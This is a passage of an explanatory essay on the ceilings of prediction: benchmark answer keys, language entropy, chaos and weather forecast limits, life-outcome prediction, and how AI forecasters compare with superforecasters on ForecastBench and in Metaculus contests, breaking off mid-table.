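The human score can be as unreliable as the answer key. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined claims that language models had surpassed people on popular tests of reading and reasoning. The human scores often came from paid crowd workers who answered a small sample of the questions, while the models answered all of them. A bored worker's score is weak evidence of what an attentive reader could do. They conclude that there was no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, but also that nobody had shown people to be better.

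A scoring rule can impose a ceiling even when the answer key and the human baseline are sound. A puzzle test might divide the number of moves a person needed by the number the machine needed, and count anything above 100% as 100%. If the person took 40 moves, a machine that takes 50 scores 80%, while machines that take 40 or 20 both score 100%. Such a test can show that a machine has reached the human level, but not that it has exceeded it.

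### Predicting the next word

If the task is to predict the next word of a text, the answer key is always right, because it is the word the author wrote. A perfect score is still impossible, because the earlier words don't determine the next one.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, tested this with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the one after. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the guesser got 79 right on the first try.

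Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, the average uncertainty about the next letter for someone who makes the best possible use of the text so far. A choice between two equally likely letters has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 26 has about 4.7 bits. He estimated that ordinary English has roughly one bit per letter once the reader has seen about 100 letters.

Entropy plays the same role here as the floor of the Brier score does in forecasting. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee". Language models receive a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability they gave to the correct word. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a penalty of 1 bit whatever happens. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has an average penalty of

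0.5 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits.

The first bit is unavoidable, and the other 0.74 is the model's own error. With real text, researchers can measure only the total, so a model's average penalty is an upper bound on the entropy, as *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) explains. The paper reports an average penalty of about 3.7 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). At three to four characters per token, that is about one bit per character, close to Shannon's estimate.

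Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter may be too high for a predictor that can use a whole book. It covers only about 100 letters of context, and he noted that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might make English more predictable. For example, a name in the first chapter of a novel can help a reader predict a word in the last. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models and found structure over long distances.

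### People are poor predictors of their own language

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested sixty people, who read passages from web pages one token at a time and guessed the next token. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same material, and a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 did better than every person in the study. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, were no better than average.

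Tokens are an unfamiliar unit for people, and the gap shrank considerably but didn't disappear when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another explanation, that the models may know more facts than the people did. That may well be true, but the comparison is still fair for finding a ceiling. Limited memory is specific to humans, and a machine that knows more names and places can make better predictions from the same text.

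Guessing the most likely word is also easier than estimating its probability, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out in discussing Shannon's game. Someone who thinks "tea" has a 60% chance and someone who thinks it has a 95% chance will both guess "tea". So Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 54 people saw two possible continuations, one real and one written by a small model, and estimated how likely each was to be real. Their estimates were worse than those of GPT-2 small, a weak model even then. This result is less certain, because people could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing.

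People write better than GPT-2 because writing is a different task from predicting text. A writer knows what they want to say and needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways any author might continue it, including typing errors, clichés and the names of strangers. People are well below the ceiling at prediction, and learning from human text clearly did not limit the models to human performance.

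### How far the models are from the floor

Nobody knows the true entropy of English, but researchers can estimate it by measuring how the penalty falls as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted a formula to the results of training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average penalty per token, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of text it learned from. The last two terms shrink toward zero as the model and its training data grow, which leaves E, the irreducible error. E was estimated at 1.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model with that error would be as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely ones.

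In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from the graphs in that paper, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82. Chinchilla, the main model in the 2022 paper, is about a quarter of a nat above the floor in the original fit and about a sixth in the new one. A modest change in the fit can therefore remove a third of the apparent room for improvement.

The meaning of E is also not entirely clear. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, interprets it as the uncertainty that remains because the text so far leaves out relevant information. Some of that information could be supplied, such as a document that answers a factual question, but Majumdar considers the gap permanent for information that could not be, such as a reader's taste in poetry. However, E comes from extending a curve to models of infinite size.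 If all the models used to fit the curve share a weakness, such as a short memory for earlier text, the estimate of E may include the effects of that weakness as if they were irreducible.

Majumdar also finds that the best benchmark scores have levelled off near 100% on several mathematics tests but well below that on most writing tests. A lower ceiling for writing could explain this, but so could disagreement among the people who grade it.

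### Telling a task's ceiling from a test's ceiling

When a score stops improving, changing the test while keeping the task the same can show whether the limit comes from the test or the task. The simplest change is to correct the answer key and rescore the same answers. If the score changes, as it did on Switchboard, errors in the key accounted for at least that part of the gap.

If the people correcting the answer key check only the questions where a machine disagrees with it, their corrections can only raise the machine's score, and any mistakes the machine has copied from the key will stay there. Faria and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing their linguist the machine transcripts.

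The next step is to write new questions of the same kind. A system that has learned the quirks of the old test will do worse on the new one, as the models did on the second set of photographs. If its score holds up and the key is sound, the remaining errors are due either to the system or to the task. If more time, a better method or more training then raises the score, the system had room to improve. If none of these helps, the score may be at the ceiling for the information provided, but a better system could still score higher.

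People scored 29% at predicting tokens. The answer key was correct, and GPT-3 got nearly twice as many right from the same text, so by this test 29% was not a ceiling of either kind.

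## How far ahead can anyone predict?

Predicting the next word of a text is hard because the earlier words don't determine it. Predicting the physical world can be hard even when the present does determine the future, because nobody can measure the present perfectly. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this in 1961, when he restarted a computer weather simulation with 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon drifted from the original until the two had nothing in common.

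### The price of looking further ahead

Suppose an error starts at size δ and grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it has grown to δe^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate, Δ. The useful horizon is therefore

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely then adds ln 10 / λ, or about 6.6 days, to the useful forecast. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. The table assumes the user can tolerate an error 100 times as large as today's measurement error.

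| Measurement error compared with today's | Useful horizon |
|---|---|
| Same as today | 13.3 days |
| 10 times smaller | 19.9 days |
| 100 times smaller | 26.6 days |
| 1,000 times smaller | 33.2 days |

Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits any intelligence, because no amount of thought can recover information that the measurements didn't contain. Better instruments help only a little, and they can't remove all uncertainty, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some at the scale of atoms.

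*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Someone who can judge the position to within a millimetre will be wrong by about 25 millimetres after two bounces, roughly the size of a disk. A machine that measured the position to within the width of an atom, ten million times more precisely, could predict only ten bounces further ahead.

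### Statistics and control

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. In London next year, July will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that one can predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could do this better than people. In more complicated systems, even the statistics can be unpredictable, for example when the system can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts.

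An agent can also control a system that it can't predict for long. A person who balances a broom on one hand doesn't need to know where it will be in a minute, because they can see it tilt and correct it several times a second. A LessWrong commenter made this point in response to Heninger and Johnson's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, objecting that skilled players can already score almost without limit, so chaos places no real ceiling on the score.

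*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction, but argues that this wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. However, an agent can control a system only if it can observe and act faster than errors grow. This is possible when balancing a broom, but much harder with a law whose effects take ten years to appear.

### The two-week limit on weather

In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, even though the formula implies that forecasters could keep extending the horizon by improving their measurements. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms, and they spread to larger features. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the horizon by less than the one before. Researchers who study predictability often reserve the name "butterfly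 effect" for this stronger limit.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces a fixed limit. Suppose an error needs five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to the largest systems themselves. In the simplest theory of turbulence, each halving of size reduces the time needed to about 63% of the previous figure. Even if the first error is in a vanishingly small feature, it reaches the largest systems after

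5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … ≈ 13.5 days.

Hakim (2025) explains in a lecture that the result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. The division found among medium-sized features implies a prediction limit of about 14 days, but the division found among the largest features would by itself set no limit.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to an even earlier source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated the figure from that rate. More realistic simulations have since given slightly longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

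In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, from several slightly different starting states and measured how long the runs took to diverge. At first, reducing the differences steadily extended the forecast horizon. Once the differences were below about a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty, further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This limit depends on the point at which Selz and Craig chose to count a forecast as useless, and a more tolerant cutoff would give a later limit.

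Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth calculate a very different limit, 129 days give or take 7, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather*. They object that nobody has ever observed how errors smaller than today's behave. Their calculation assumes a forecaster who knows the atmosphere's present state and its laws perfectly but can't know the quantum details of incoming sunlight. They use the amounts of energy involved to work out how long that uncertainty would take to spread through the whole atmosphere. But if tiny errors grow as they do in ICON, the uncertainty from the first day's sunlight would ruin the forecast much sooner.

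### Weather models that learn from data

Weather forecasters have relied for decades on computer models that solve equations of physics, so the best "human" forecast already comes from a computer. Newer AI models instead learn from about 40 years of records how the weather tends to change over a few hours or a day, and they repeat that step to make longer forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physical models on a wide range of common measures for forecasts of up to two weeks, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

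Neural networks can forecast the weather from past data, which some researchers had thought was hopeless. One estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, far longer than the age of the universe. That may have been a fair estimate for the method it assumed, which searches the records for a day very similar to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks instead learn a general rule and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a storm in another, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

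AI models also do worse than physical ones in some important cases. Simon (2026), in *AI and weather forecasts*, reports that the main American physical model warned of heavy snow several days before the blizzard that hit the northeastern United States in February, while AI models were less certain. The storm dropped 20 inches of snow on Central Park, and the AI models had few similar storms to learn from. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes a similar weakness with hurricane intensity to records that don't capture rapid changes in enough detail. In September, for example, Hurricane Polo strengthened from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. These failures come from limited data and don't show that the storms were unpredictable.

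AI weather models have tended to become unreliable beyond two weeks. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted or failed to reproduce the seasons (*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*). Dong and Mengaldo (2026) had more success by predicting only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere (*S2S-JEPA*). Their model is about as good as the leading European physical model, and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. UDN's *氣象預報可在六週前 AI突破混沌理論極限* reports that researchers from MIT and Microsoft doubled the accuracy of the European model's forecasts for weeks two to six by training an AI system to correct that model's errors.

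Lorenz's limit, which comes from chaos theory, applies to the weather on a particular day, while forecasts this far ahead usually concern averages over a week or more. A forecaster can correctly predict a wet fortnight in March without predicting which days it will rain. A forecast of that kind wouldn't support the headline of that last report, which claims that AI has broken the limit.

### A forecast fitted to the future

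Vonich and Hakim's experiment challenges the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather of 2020 in retrospect. They started from the best available estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given day and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates.

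They did this for 732 starting times, and the error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. By the common technical definition used here, a forecast is useful if its departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

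Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the following month's weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. If these states exist, the atmosphere might be predictable for at least that long at large scales, and errors in small features might affect large ones less than Lorenz thought. Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?*, a news story for *Science*, that other experts were cautious about the adjustments.

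However, the adjusted starting states may contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own, rather than being closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. The adjustments reduced the error in GraphCast's four-day forecasts by 62%, but in Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that part of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

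Another reason is that AI models may leave out the process that is thought to limit predictability. Selz and Craig repeated their test on six of them. Some, including Pangu-Weather, behaved as though better measurements could extend forecasts forever. GraphCast showed a limit of about 15 days, but this came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. The limit changed when the same model ran on a different kind of processor.

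Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI forecasts are so good partly because the models lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest features, so the models learn the average effect of those features on larger ones without learning how quickly errors in the small features grow. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time, and so captures faster changes, does so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also needs 24 times as many steps, which gives its errors more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a much simpler artificial system, where they could control exactly what the training data left out.

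In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each case. This reduced the error at ten days by as much as adjusting the starting state had. Even a correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with 36.7 million, reduced the error by 71%. So a large improvement made once the outcome is known doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

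They then allowed changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The resulting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without this restriction. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't clearly separate meaningful corrections from overfitting, which is matching the details of one case in a way that wouldn't help with the next.

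The two-week limit has held up so far, although the evidence for it comes largely from simulations. If it is right, forecasts of the weather on a particular day can't be extended much further ahead, but they can still become much more accurate within the two weeks.

### Predicting people's lives

No one has equations for a human life, so researchers look for the limits of prediction by trying to predict as well as they can. The largest attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of 4,242 American families, most with unmarried parents. The study had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age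 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They showed the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions for others.

The measure was R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, because √(1 − 0.2) is 0.89. The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert, including the mother's education, and the best of the 160 teams did only slightly better.

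The teams used very different methods, but they struggled with the same families, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the main problem was something other than the choice of method, perhaps too few families to learn from or information the study had never collected. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They found that some important influences were missing from the data, some were poorly measured, and some were events after the child turned nine, which no survey at that age could have recorded.

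Better data can capture influences that were missing or poorly measured, so the scores don't mark a ceiling for every possible forecaster. But a forecaster who has to commit when the child is nine may be unable to foresee later events, such as a death in the family when the child is 13, however much they know.

A low R² can also make a good forecast of rare events look like a failure. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction, the other half have a 10% chance, and no available information would distinguish them further. A forecaster who knew each family's chance exactly would be at the ceiling, and could tell a charity which families are five times as likely to need help, but would have an R² of only 0.03.

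### Online posts and complex systems

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues looked for a limit to how well the spread of Twitter posts can be predicted. They had far more data than the Fragile Families teams, including details of the users, the content and how widely each user's earlier posts had spread. Even so, their best model explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread.

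To test whether more data would improve predictions, researchers simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter. They had built the network, so they knew everything about it. Predictions could be very good if all posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. The best achievable score fell sharply if the appeal varied even slightly from post to post, or if the forecaster was slightly unsure of it. So the spread of real posts may be hard to predict even with almost perfect information, although this depends on how closely people behave like the simulation.

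*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on whether AI could plan an economy. Based on such studies, Sunstein thinks AI will struggle to predict anything that depends on a very large number of variables, especially in systems whose parts influence each other. He gives the example of whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather. He also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, where he says the models did "only slightly better" than chance. That is fair for four of the outcomes, but less so for hardship and grades.

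Sunstein also mentions a coin toss, which is a less convincing example. Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up. An ordinary toss is unpredictable because nobody measures the coin's speed and spin as it leaves the thumb. A machine with a fast camera might be able to measure them.

Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew everything might predict even the most complex events, but says nobody can collect enough data. His limit is therefore practical and could move as data improve, though he expects some predictions to stay vague anyway. He also allows that AI can sometimes forecast better than people. His argument gives good reason to doubt that machines will ever predict people's lives in detail, but no reason to think that the best human forecasters are already close to whatever limit exists.

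### How to establish a limit

Proving a limit on prediction requires knowing a system's laws, how fast errors grow in it, and some uncertainty that nobody can remove. An idealised pinball table meets all three conditions, but the atmosphere doesn't quite, because every calculation of its limit depends on a model that might be wrong about very small errors. The limit for weather is therefore an estimate, and one method can give 13 days while another gives 129.

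For social systems, the best estimates come from letting the same events play out more than once. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They divided most participants at random into eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise the groups developed quite different tastes. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. Since the songs were the same and the groups began alike, the differences between groups show how much of a song's success nobody could have predicted by knowing the songs and the typical listener.

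Nobody can rerun a childhood or an election, so we can only suspect a limit on how well they can be predicted, because many good forecasters have failed to do better. A single forecaster with better data could show that the suspected limit was wrong.

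## Are the best human forecasters near the limit for world events?

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in geopolitical forecasting, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. They think the same is true of many other real-world mental tasks, and that machines will far outdo people on relatively few.

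They don't specify how much to allow for poor calibration, which people could largely correct with a simple formula, or how large a lead would count as meaningful. Therefore, only a large AI lead would clearly refute the prediction.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The best-known test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events. Its "dataset questions" are generated automatically from public data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Its "market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

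In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several language models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. None of these figures is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

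AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, where they have the advantage that they can look up a lot of data quickly. In July, a system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions for the first time. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that AI systems might later exceed superforecasters.

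Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that the test shows AI systems have even matched superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on those. The institute itself says this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

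Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Matching people who work alone therefore isn't a proper test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they expect teams to be especially hard to beat.

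Good Judgment also criticises the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company says these are really dataset questions, since sports and climate records settle them, and that its clients ask about new political situations and risks for which there is little data.

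The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 to update its outdated baseline. Good Judgment warned that another round like the last would only "reset the clock", and called for a contest in which people and machines update their forecasts over time on questions chosen by decision-makers.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for some questions, and a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the institute's earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and the prices it was given. Nobody has shown how much the current leading systems copy the prices.

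A forecaster that always repeats the market price gets the market's Brier score, no matter how intelligent it is or how much it knows about the events. If the market is about as accurate as superforecasters, the copier will be too. Widespread copying could therefore make AI scores level off near the human level even if the ceiling were much higher.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system that forecast US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by only 0.08² = 0.0064. Had there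 been no cut, they would have received the worst possible score. It takes many such decisions to tell good judgment from overconfidence.

Betting profits are better evidence that a forecaster is doing more than copying, because nobody can make money by agreeing with the price. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at Preseen, a rival company, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many bettors always include some luck. A bot can also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, which takes speed more than foresight.

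### Contests with current professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. A team of bots and a team of ten human professionals answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their record on the platform. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing what the professionals have said.

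For the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Choosing them by their results on the questions the teams shared would have rewarded luck. The teams then competed on 99 questions about subjects such as petrol prices, company announcements and government decisions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

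The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

For example, if the bots gave a probability of 63% and the professionals gave 60%, the bots score about 5. A negative average means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened and that the professionals had put at 60%.

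| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 59.8% |

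Good Judgment had cited the earlier contests as evidence that people were still far ahead, but nearly all of that lead disappeared in 2026. Wilson reported in September that professionals had narrowly beaten bots in the spring contest (*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026), and on 1 December that they had won again in the summer, by 0.26 points a question with a p-value of 0.935 (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time.

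A p-value that high implies a margin of error of about six points (the source of the approximate interval in the table), so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side as well as with a tie. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in the spring, a contest with about 100 questions can reliably detect only a lead of five points or more, and detecting a two-point lead would take more than 600.

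In the spring results, the bots were 3.5 points ahead on questions that asked for a number but 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Metaculus warns against reading much into the results for each type because the samples are small. The professionals did better on 64% of all questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

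Individual bots remained weaker than the team. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and the bot from Cassi, the company that later led ForecastBench, finished behind all ten. By the summer, only four professionals outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points that summer, so combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good.

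### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and Metaculus (2026) describes it as its most popular human tournament. Bots can enter but can't win prizes.

The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the ceiling than the team contests are. When hundreds of people and machines compete, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into a team, but it doesn't do this with the best human entrants in the Cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Preseen's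 bot had come third in the spring Cup, so the writer had no reason to play them down.

The article argues that AI forecasters aren't close to their own ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix. Many can't read web pages that rely on JavaScript, and they sometimes misapply the rules of probability. They make up for weaker judgment with far more research. An AI can do work in half an hour that would take the writer a week, and for one question Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. If the bots reach parity despite these faults, fixing the faults should put them ahead, though perhaps not far ahead if better research and judgment make little difference on most questions.

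### What sport and films suggest about the ceiling

None of these contests measures how well a perfect forecaster would do. Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be near the limit, relies on a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, which Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten. In that study, prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. The markets combined the knowledge of many people with money at stake, so if they could barely improve on a simple model, perhaps no forecaster could remove much of the remaining error.

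Alexander replies that the same figures can look large. The simplest model of a football game used only which team was at home. Adding the two teams' win-loss records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, so all the market's other information helped half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The statistical model for films was also better than it sounds, because it used the number of screens each film would open on and how often people had searched for it online.

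He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts of new players to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch if the result were obvious. To address this objection, the study includes a separate analysis of games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0, compared with 13.5 for the model based on wins and losses, so the market still had only a small advantage. Alexander isn't convinced, because the best forecasters do so much better on world events than the markets did on football.

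His evidence is how much each group improved on forecasting 50% for everything, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on it by 0.04 and Metaculus's professionals by 0.13. This somewhat overstates the professionals' advantage, because about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "no". Someone who knew only that could forecast 30% every time and score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, an improvement of 0.04 without knowing anything about the events. The professionals' remaining improvement of 0.09 is still more than twice that of the sports markets, so Alexander is right that one can't apply the figures for sport directly to politics.

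The professionals' own score on this reckoning is about 0.12, and the floor could be anywhere at or below that. If the floor were 0.12, the professionals would already be perfect, and the questions would be as unpredictable as events that each have either a 14% or an 86% chance of happening. World events could be that unpredictable, but the scores would be the same if half of the 0.12 were the forecasters' own error.

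The small gap between the markets and the simple models therefore shows only that people's extra knowledge added little. Both could still have been far from the ceiling, because both could have lacked the same important information. In the 2010s, researchers showed that ordinary forecasters were below the ceiling by finding people who forecast much better. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that these superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

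Alexander adds that some questions may depend very little on chance. He suggests that someone who understood both AI and economics extremely well might be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This is his weakest example, because the answer also depends on laws and elections before then, which small accidents could change in ways no one can foresee.

### Alexander's three anchors

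Alexander then tries to estimate where the ceiling is. He uses a scale loosely based on Metaculus scores, on which forecasting 50% for everything scores −20, the average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at about 30, professionals at about 35, and Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, at 40 to 50. For each of his three estimates, or anchors, he assumes the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance did.

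The first anchor is the improvement from simple statistical models to prediction markets in the 2010 study. If the best possible AI beat the best people by a similar proportion, it would score about 56. The second is Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals, which is 15 points if Samotsvety scores 50. An AI with the same lead over Samotsvety would score 65. The third comes from chess, where top players are perhaps three pawns short of perfect play. Alexander estimates that this gap is about three times a world champion's lead over an average grandmaster, treats the champion's lead as equivalent to Samotsvety's lead over the professionals, and arrives at about 85.

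To show what these scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. On average, his three AIs would give it 54%, 56% and 62%. An AI that was better informed than the market would raise some forecasts and lower others, so its individual adjustments could be larger than these averages suggest. If we assume it is well calibrated and divides the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, we can calculate its forecast for each group.

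| Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts for the two groups | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
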